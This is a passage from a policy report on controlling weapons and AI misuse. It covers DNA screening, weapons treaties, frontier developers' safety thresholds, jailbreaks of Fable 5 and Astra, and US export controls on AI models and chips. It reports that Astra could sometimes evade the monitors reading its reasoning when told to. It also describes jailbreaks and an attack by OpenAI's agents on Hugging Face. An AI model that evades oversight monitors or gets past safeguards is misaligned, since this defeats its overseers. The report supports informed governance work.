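- A buyer could divide an order among several suppliers, none of which would see the whole of it.
- The rule covers new benchtop machines but not the many already in use. It encourages manufacturers to buy old ones back without obliging them to.
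- The National Institute of Standards and Technology has to make the system work and may not get enough money to do so.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, argues in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that Congress could extend screening to the remaining customers. A bipartisan bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026, would require suppliers to screen, according to an opinion article in The Scientist. In June 2026, researchers, security experts and former White House officials called for a mandate in an open letter, the biotechnology magazine GEN (2026) reported.

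Screening is also central to biosecurity policy in the European Union, the United Kingdom and New Zealand (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026, *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). But policy there does not always legally require companies to screen. Britain's 2024 guidance, for example, left the decision to suppliers. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares voluntary guidance, conditions on research funding and a binding law as options for the EU. Many suppliers in other countries, particularly poorer ones, have no explicit obligation to screen.

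Sentinel Bio, which funds work in this field, wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Partial coverage helps less than that percentage suggests, because an attacker needs only one careless supplier. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, add the condition that outsiders should not be able to tell which suppliers might let an order through, which would partly make up for the gap in coverage.

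Unlike a treaty, a purchasing rule can spread without negotiation. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign companies may adopt American standards to keep selling to American laboratories. That might bring in suppliers whose governments would never sign an agreement with the United States. The rule would not affect a government that makes DNA in its own laboratories for a weapons programme, which is the case treaties are meant to deal with.

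### A treaty with inspectors and a treaty without

States have banned chemical and biological weapons outright, but they check compliance with the two bans very differently. Unlike these bans, the nuclear treaty allows some members to keep their weapons.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1997 | 1975 | 1970 |
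| Who may have the weapon | No member | No member | Five recognised nuclear-weapon states |
| Compulsory declarations | Stockpiles, weapons plants and certain industrial chemicals | None | Nuclear material in members without weapons |
| Routine inspections | Yes | None | Yes, in members without weapons |

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Its inspectors watched members destroy more than 70,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, ending with the last of the United States' stockpile in 2023. The inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand an inspection at short notice, although none did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

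Inspection has not prevented every violation. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared a stockpile, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had kept using chemical weapons. Russia declared its stockpile destroyed in 2017. Three years later, someone poisoned the dissident Alexei Navalny with Novichok, a nerve agent developed by Soviet scientists during the Cold War. Russia denied responsibility. Inspectors could confirm the destruction of thousands of tonnes in declared depots, but finding a few grams in an undeclared laboratory is much harder. Their work has still made it very hard to keep a chemical arsenal large enough for a war.

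The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. Its members are supposed to exchange information every year to build trust, but many send nothing. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France each have a veto. In 2022 Russia used this procedure to accuse the United States of military biological work in Ukraine. Only China joined Russia in voting for an investigation, and the treaty gave neither side a way to prove its case.

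The Soviet Union had shown long before how little such a ban can prevent. In 1972 it took formal charge of the convention together with the United States and Britain, but over the following years it built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of the programme was inside Biopreparat, an organisation that presented itself as a civilian maker of medicines. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

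In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a leak, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the Biological Weapons Convention gave nobody the right to inspect the site. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Britain, the United States and Russia then agreed to visit one another's sites, but the arrangement broke down within a few years.

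A programme of that size went undetected partly because biological weapons are hard to inspect for. Making them takes much the same equipment as making vaccines, and a laboratory can grow a large quantity of microbes from a tiny sample, so inspectors have no stockpile to count as they would count shells. AI does not make inspection easier, since someone can store a design on any computer.

From 1995 to 2001 members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to relevant sites and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch a determined cheat and would expose the secrets of drug companies and defensive research. Supporters answered that even imperfect visits would have made a programme like Biopreparat more expensive to run and riskier to hide. The Soviet case partly supports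 both sides. The programme's civilian cover could have deceived visitors, but a right to investigate on site at Sverdlovsk might have settled the question within weeks.

Members are now trying again through a working group that has spent almost four years on proposals for a 2027 review conference. Compliance and verification are among its seven subjects. By the end of its August 2026 session, the group had made progress on a body to follow scientific developments and had five negotiating days left to finish its report, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Some members still wanted easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful purposes, while others wanted to keep the right to refuse transfers.

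DNA screening could give states something smaller to agree on. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2026) argues that screening already fits members' duties under the convention, because it controls access to dangerous sequences without hampering peaceful work. Such an agreement would help against terrorists, but a secret state programme would remain as hard to detect as it was in 1979.

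### Why fissile material makes the nuclear case different

Secrecy about bomb design stopped being the main barrier to nuclear weapons decades ago. In the 1960s the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from published sources. They had produced a credible design by 1967. AI therefore helps less with nuclear weapons than with biological ones. It might speed up engineering work for a government that already has a programme, but a terrorist would need more than a perfect design to build a bomb.

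Such a person lacks highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Neither occurs naturally in usable form, and making them takes large, expensive industrial plants that are difficult to hide. Nor can anyone grow more from a small sample, as they could with a virus. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can therefore measure how much nuclear material a country has and compare the result with its records, which nobody can do for microbes.

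The system has failed where a state hid its facilities or refused inspection. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003, and tested its first bomb in 2006. Both failures came from a government's refusal to cooperate, which better control of AI models would not have changed.

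States that already have nuclear weapons face much weaker limits. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require its five recognised nuclear powers to open their military material to inspectors, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Since the 1990s, diplomats have discussed a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons but have made almost no progress. The controls that keep this material from terrorists do not limit how much of it each nuclear-armed state can hold.

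## What must AI developers do to prevent misuse?

AI developers control the model itself, at least until its parameters become public, while DNA suppliers and nuclear inspectors control materials. Most of what developers do to prevent misuse began as company policy, and the European Union and some American states have since turned parts of it into law. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy work in much the same way.

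### From test to release

The developer first chooses which abilities it considers dangerous, usually including help with cyberattacks and with chemical or biological weapons, and sets a capability threshold for each. It then tests each new model, sometimes using a version without the usual refusals, because refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. If the model reaches a threshold, or the developer can't rule out that it does, it applies stronger safeguards. Finally, the developer decides whether to release the model to everyone, limit it to selected users, or hold it back.

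OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes several layers of safeguards. OpenAI trains the model to refuse certain requests and runs classifiers, separate programs that check conversations as they happen. One kind monitors the model's internal activity while it writes. If the pattern suggests that a harmful answer is coming, the system stops sending text to the user until another program has checked the content. A fast classifier also scans every conversation for biology and hacking, and passes anything it flags to a slower model that can block the answer.

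OpenAI also applies safeguards to whole accounts, because a person can divide an attack into requests that each seem harmless, as the spy group GTG-1002 did with Claude in 2025. Someone who repeatedly asks for pieces of an exploit may get a stricter version of the model, an invitation to apply for trusted access as a vetted user, or a ban.

### OpenAI's two cyber decisions

The Preparedness Framework has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A High model removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at larger scale, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, with the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model passed the company's mark on capture-the-flag challenges, a set of flawed web applications, and 15 simulated network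 attacks. It completed 12 of the 15 attacks and its predecessor completed eight, with one success in 16 attempts counting as a pass.

OpenAI considered good results on all three tests necessary but not sufficient to show that a model had reached the High level, partly because the simulated networks lacked the defences and monitoring of a well-protected target. It applied the safeguards anyway because it could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex had the ability. Irregular also tested the model, which completed none of the multi-stage attacks in another test. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes the High label as conservative.

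Most users would have noticed few restrictions. Anyone who logged in could use the cyber abilities of OpenAI's model by default, but people who often did high-risk work had to verify their identity. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company's monitors also sent suspicious requests to an older model with weaker cyber skills.

A model reaches the much higher Critical threshold if it can either find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra, which was still in development. On 1 September, OpenAI decided that Astra had reached it.

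The standard tests were a poor guide by then. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known flaws into working exploits, but it may have learned about some of those flaws in training. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 more recent flaws, during which Astra found and used two zero-days. Company experts also had the model attack a browser and an operating system with extra protections. OpenAI reports that Astra escaped the browser's sandbox, which is supposed to contain malicious web pages, and ran commands on the underlying computer. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

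Irregular's results were less clear. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The definition of Critical depends on attacks on such targets, so OpenAI could have argued for the lower label. It instead relied on its own experts' results and chose the higher one.

A Critical model needs safeguards during development as well as after release. OpenAI encrypted saved copies of Astra, isolated its training systems more strictly and monitored everything the model did with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the extra caution to the early evidence about Astra and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The company paused some training for two weeks after that attack. It held back a large training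 run for future versions of Astra until 28 August and released Astra itself six days later.

OpenAI gave the public a version of GPT-6 Astra that helps with defensive work, such as reviewing code for flaws, but blocks the creation of exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. The full cyber abilities went first to a small group of testers, which Fortune (2026) reports included the US government and companies that OpenAI would not name. OpenAI planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, its trusted-access programme for defenders. The two versions performed differently in OpenAI's own tests.

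| Share of requests Astra completes | Standard version | With Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulated attacks to test a system's defences | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Daybreak Blue leaves some limits in place. In a separate test, Astra fully completed only 3.5 per cent of arbitrary cyber requests even with this access.

These restrictions hinder defenders too. A small company without trusted access will rarely get the exploit that would show which of its flaws are most urgent. OpenAI also expected that its safeguards might mistakenly slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

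Trusted access also affects relations between states, because OpenAI chooses which governments to trust. It gave the American government early access and is restricting access from places it considers high-risk. That is a sensible way to keep exploits from criminals, but a Chinese official could see it as giving a rival state a powerful means of attack.

### Anthropic's decisions on chemical and biological weapons

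Anthropic also has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A CB-1 model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 concerns new weapons, which require much rarer expertise.

In June 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as CB-1 but decided it did not reach CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) calls this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also states that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

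Anthropic released one model in two forms. Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, went only to vetted partners, beginning with organisations that defend important software. Fable 5, which anyone could use, has classifiers for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. When the classifiers detect a cyber request, the older model Opus 4.8 answers instead, so Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks despite its greater underlying ability.

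Anthropic made the same formal decision about Opus 5.5 in September, classing it as CB-1 but not CB-2. Yet it gave Opus 5.5 broader safeguards than earlier CB-1 models such as Opus 5, limiting some biology research that could be used for good or harm. The cheaper Sonnet 5.5 kept the older safeguards. Anthropic (2026) estimates that Sonnet 5.5 is much less able than Opus 5.5 to help develop new weapons. The threshold alone therefore did not determine the safeguards, since two models on the same side of it received different ones.

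### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act puts the heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must test the model, reduce its risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

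A code of practice explains how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. It lists cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the risks developers must assess. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

California's law, in force since January 2026, mainly requires openness. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. Such promises used to be voluntary, but the state's attorney general can now sue a company that ignores its framework. The law does not set the thresholds used in these frameworks, so a company with a weak framework could comply more easily than one with a strict framework.

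The California law also covers cyberattacks more narrowly than weapons. Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon counts as a catastrophic risk if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. A cyberattack of that size counts only if the AI acts without meaningful human oversight. The definition might therefore exclude attacks in which a person directs the model and approves its main steps, as in the 2025 espionage campaign.

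New York's law largely follows California's and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier developers.

China's binding 2023 measures require a company whose public AI service could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The measures prohibit content that incites subversion or promotes terrorism, for example, but set no capability thresholds for hacking or weapons. China's AI Safety Governance Framework covers both dangers. Its second version, published in 2025, warns that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The framework is guidance and carries no penalties of its own.

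| Rules | Cyberattacks and weapons named? | Who checks | Penalty | Military and intelligence use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, in the Act's preamble and the code of practice | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Exempt if the system is exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes |
| California | Weapons, yes; cyberattacks only without meaningful human oversight | Attorney general; the emergency services office receives incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation | Lawful federal activity does not count as a catastrophic risk |
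| New York | Largely as in California | Attorney general; a new office in the financial regulator | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Largely as in California |
| China's 2023 measures | Not as capability thresholds | Cyberspace Administration and other ministries | Warnings, suspension of the service, penalties under other laws | Outside the rules unless the service is offered to the public |

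The American fines are small for the companies concerned. California requires only developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework, so the maximum fine for one violation is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. A European fine could be 15 times that share. The Commission can also withdraw a model, which could cost the developer more than either fine.

The exemptions matter more for competition between states. A European army could commission a model solely for attacking networks without the AI Act applying to it, and China's measures would not cover a model that its army used internally. Developers can restrict military customers by contract, which has led to disputes, but those restrictions protect the public only as long as the developer insists on them.

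Congress had passed no general law on frontier models by September 2026, although the federal government had issued an order against two Anthropic models in June. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord covers how companies supervise themselves but does not specify which kinds of misuse they must prevent. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it has no penalty, and military work would need no exemption.

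### When the developer is the judge

OpenAI and Anthropic each decided whether their own models were safe enough to sell. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide. Fortune reports that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. The company therefore has a financial reason to conclude that its safeguards are good enough.

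OpenAI does not appear to have hidden bad news about Astra. It twice chose the stricter cyber label on uncertain evidence, and it published a finding that weakens the case for its monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), when testers told Astra to evade the monitors that read its reasoning, it sometimes could, and its reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. But outsiders know this because OpenAI chose to publish it. The company keeps its full safeguards report private, arguing that some details would help attackers.

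A developer can also change the threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, describes how Anthropic reworded CB-2. The earlier wording focused on helping moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under the new wording, a model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but the new threshold sounds harder to meet, and the finding that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers seems closer to the old one. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Anthropic changed the wording because it was unclear or because it had become inconvenient.

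### Getting past the safeguards

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to give help that its developer has forbidden. Before Astra's release, four private firms searched for serious jailbreaks and found none. OpenAI's own testers, who had the advantage of being able to read the model's reasoning and internal safety rules, found new ones that produced help with exploits, and the company added protections against them. OpenAI still thinks some widely reusable jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind. Anthropic similarly says that breaking Fable 5's cyber safeguards is extremely difficult but not impossible.

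Biological safeguards also have gaps. SecureBio found that Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It answered 95.3 per cent of harmless requests, down from 99 per cent. Its failures to refuse the other 17 per cent of harmful requests were not all equally dangerous, because an answer can be vague or useless.

OpenAI argues that one forbidden answer is not enough to make a biological weapon. An attacker would need repeated help as the work went wrong, and each further request would risk a block or a ban. This argument is persuasive for laboratory work, where most novices have failed even with AI. It is less reassuring for cyberattacks, because an attacker who gets one working exploit can use it on many computers even after being banned.

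Trusted access creates another target for thieves. Criminals have already stolen companies' keys to AI services and used them for weeks, and an account with Daybreak Blue would be more valuable. OpenAI requires individual members to turn on stronger account security and keeps monitoring them, but a thief who took over an account would still start with permissions that ordinary customers lack.

### Competitors and outside audit

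In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the revised policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The revision also puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk, according to *Section 2*, a set of unofficial notes on the policy. A related provision in OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change and judges that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

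Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace. This is partly right, because a pause by Anthropic would not remove a rival's model from the market. But if every developer reasons this way, none of them will pause. A promise to pause is also weakest in a close race, when companies have the strongest reasons to cut corners. OpenAI's delays in August 2026 show that a developer will sometimes slow down alone, though only for weeks.

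An outside auditor could help most with the problem of companies judging themselves. The auditor would need the private safeguards report and a version of the model without refusals. It could then check whether the tests were fair, whether the company had a good reason for moving a threshold, and whether it had followed its own policy. Irregular, SecureBio and Britain's AISI already do part of this work by testing models, but none of them can stop a release.

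Developers have reasonable concerns about giving outsiders this much access. Few people have the necessary skills, and a leaked report could teach attackers how to get past the safeguards. Sending reports confidentially to a regulator would reduce the risk of leaks. The European code already asks signatories to use independent evaluators, with exceptions such as when they cannot find qualified ones. The auditor promised in the White House accord would have less authority, since no law requires the company to act on the findings. Even a strong auditor could not tell Anthropic whether a Chinese competitor would also pause.

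## Can export controls keep dangerous models and chips from rivals and criminals?

A government that cannot make a foreign competitor slow down can try to keep the technology from it. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. For 18 days in June 2026, it also applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) describes these as the first export controls aimed at specific AI models.

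### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to vetted partners on 9 June. On 12 June, a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, wherever that person was. The order took effect immediately and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

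Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the danger. Reuters later saw a copy. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, and he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed.

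The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

Officials had acted after learning of a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave the same work to other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit code, even the older and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If those tests were fair, the order kept foreigners from using an ability that a Chinese company already offered.

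Anthropic was defending its own product. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports the administration's account, which is that the company had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told members of Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", S&P Global (2026) reports. He also said that such an order did not need the review by the State, Defense and Energy departments that an ordinary licence application gets.

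The government backed down in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. The list included more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model. Fable 5 stayed under export controls, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

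On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. In return, according to his letter as reported by The Indian Express (2026), Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier. The company says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

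The government still claims this power. Kessler told Congress that AI companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not use the voluntary process for showing new models to the government before release. Companies that have watched a competitor lose its two best products overnight may feel compelled to use it.

### When using a model counts as exporting it

Under American law, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States makes a "deemed export" to that person's home country, even if nothing crosses a border. For example, a chip designer in California that shows a controlled blueprint to a visiting Indian engineer is deemed to have exported it to India. Citizens and lawful residents of the United States do not count as foreign nationals.

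That rule was written for things a person can read and take away. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, but never sees the model's parameters or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a release of the model's technology is "a considerable stretch". According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department's BIS had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and they were still on its website in June. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought BIS lacked that power.

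The department's best reply would be that a model's answers can be used to copy it. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers to a very large number of questions. But existing rules do not treat a similar risk of copying as a release. They exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, although a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, claiming that the order exceeded the department's powers.

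Even if Congress passed the bill, AI companies would still struggle to verify who is using their models. An online service may know a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location, none of which proves citizenship. Software can also make a user in Moscow appear to be in Ohio. Business customers are even harder to check because many build the model into their own products and internal tools, so a request may reach Anthropic from a program, with no sign of the person behind it. Each of these businesses might have to work out which of its employees, contractors and affiliates can reach the model, directly or indirectly (Mondaq, 2026).

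Nationality is also a poor guide to danger. A ransomware operator from Texas would have passed Lutnick's test, while a German hospital's security team would have failed it. A foreign spy could have used an access key stolen from an American company, as criminals had already done with other AI services. Trusted access, which depends on who a user is and what work they do, fits the problem better. By 26 June the government had moved part of the way towards this approach, since its list named organisations and covered their foreign staff.

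### Allies and customers

Anthropic had spent the spring giving foreign defenders access to Mythos. By early June about 200 organisations had some version of it, the newest 150 of them in 15 countries (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups*, 2026). The European Union had negotiated for weeks to get access, then lost it within days (Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). Even parts of the National Security Agency, America's electronic spying service, lost Mythos 5, although the agency may have kept earlier versions (Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026).

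More than 80 security executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government in an open letter to lift the restrictions. They warned that the order would weaken defenders while adversaries kept improving (Turner, *Cyber Leaders Warn Anthropic Ban Could Weaken Defenders*). Politicians and other public figures in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands called the order a "wake-up call" (Tom's Hardware, *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*). Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, found it absurd that a government in favour of selling advanced chips to China would bar Britain from the best American models (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

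Losing one tool for eighteen days probably did the allies little direct harm, but it did lasting damage to their confidence that they can rely on it. A hospital network that builds its defences around an American model now has to plan for losing it on a Friday evening, and a Chinese open-weight model that nobody can switch off looks more attractive. Not everyone blamed the government. Peter Girnus, a security researcher quoted by Kahn, thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing its product as a munition in its publicity.

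In late June, OpenAI avoided an order by limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. The broadcaster CNA reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

His objection has some force, because an official who chooses the customers can reward friends and punish critics. The administration was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, and some observers saw the June order as more punishment. But if a model is too dangerous for general release, someone has to choose who gets it, and a developer choosing alone has its own commercial interests. Published criteria would help whether an official or a developer chooses. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick for his criteria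 on 18 June, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026).

### Chips, bought and rented

Chips are easier to control than a model's answers because each chip has a serial number, someone has to ship it, and inspectors can count it. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint like this. That slightly overstates the case, since the June order cut off every foreign user within hours. A model that runs only on its developer's servers also has a chokepoint, until its parameters become public.

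The United States has rewritten its chip controls several times, mostly to close a gap in the previous version.

| Date | Change | Gap or exception |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment bound for China | Nvidia could sell China chips designed to fall just under the limits |
| October 2023 | Limits that also catch weaker chips; licences for more than 40 countries, to stop resale | Chinese companies could rent computing power abroad |
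| January 2025 | Worldwide licences, national quotas and controls on model parameters (the AI Diffusion Rule) | The Trump administration never enforced it |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | Smaller amounts need no licence |

Renting was a serious gap in the controls. They already applied worldwide to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, so a Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary could not freely buy the chips, but it could pay another company to use theirs. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that selling computing power was a service outside its rules because the seller does not send the customer any hardware, software or technology.

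Chinese companies took advantage of this on a large scale. Dylan Patel, a semiconductor analyst, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 interview, that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was among the top customers of several American cloud companies. He estimated that Malaysia had been adding around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He said much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese firms.

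BIS released a rule on remote access to AI chips on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from China or about 20 other restricted countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch.

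A company just under the limit, with 12 million units, would need roughly a year or slightly more to perform 10²⁵ operations, the amount at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. This assumes 16-bit operations and chips running at 40 per cent of their top speed, since training usually achieves less than half. Frontier developers use far more computing power than that and cannot wait a year, so the limit does obstruct the training of leading models. However, 750 chips are plenty for running finished models to attack other people's networks.

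Several other provisions deal with ways around the rule:

- Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot split a large contract between two connected sites.
- The rule covers a middleman who trains or supplies a model for a restricted company, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).
- It covers chips already installed abroad if the data centre starts using them for restricted customers. Operators that were already over the limit have 90 days to get a licence, which gives them until mid-February 2027 (Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026)).
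- Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need licences because BIS sees a high risk that someone will divert them. American companies there are exempt if they report on their use.

Export controls depend heavily on whether data centres can find out who their customers are. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers must treat it as a warning sign if a data centre fails to provide information about its customers. A shell company with a false owner might still pass, and BIS has limited means of catching it. The bureau's enforcement budget was $122 million when Kessler asked Congress for $301 million in July. By then it had added no names to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

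American policy on direct sales has moved the other way. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, but not its newer and faster Blackwell chips, to approved customers in China, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. The next month BIS, which had previously presumed that it would refuse such sales, began to consider them case by case. Supporters argue that Chinese developers who depend on American chips have less reason to support a domestic industry. But allowing the sales is hard to reconcile with the November rule, which required a data centre in Malaysia to get a licence before renting H200s to a Chinese company that could apply to buy them outright. BIS also reviews the rental applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), so the effect of both policies depends on decisions that outsiders will rarely see.

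### How soon others catch up

Neither kind of control prevents access to a model that is already free to download. Britain's AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, that lag means open-weight models can handle tasks about a third to just over half as long as frontier models can.

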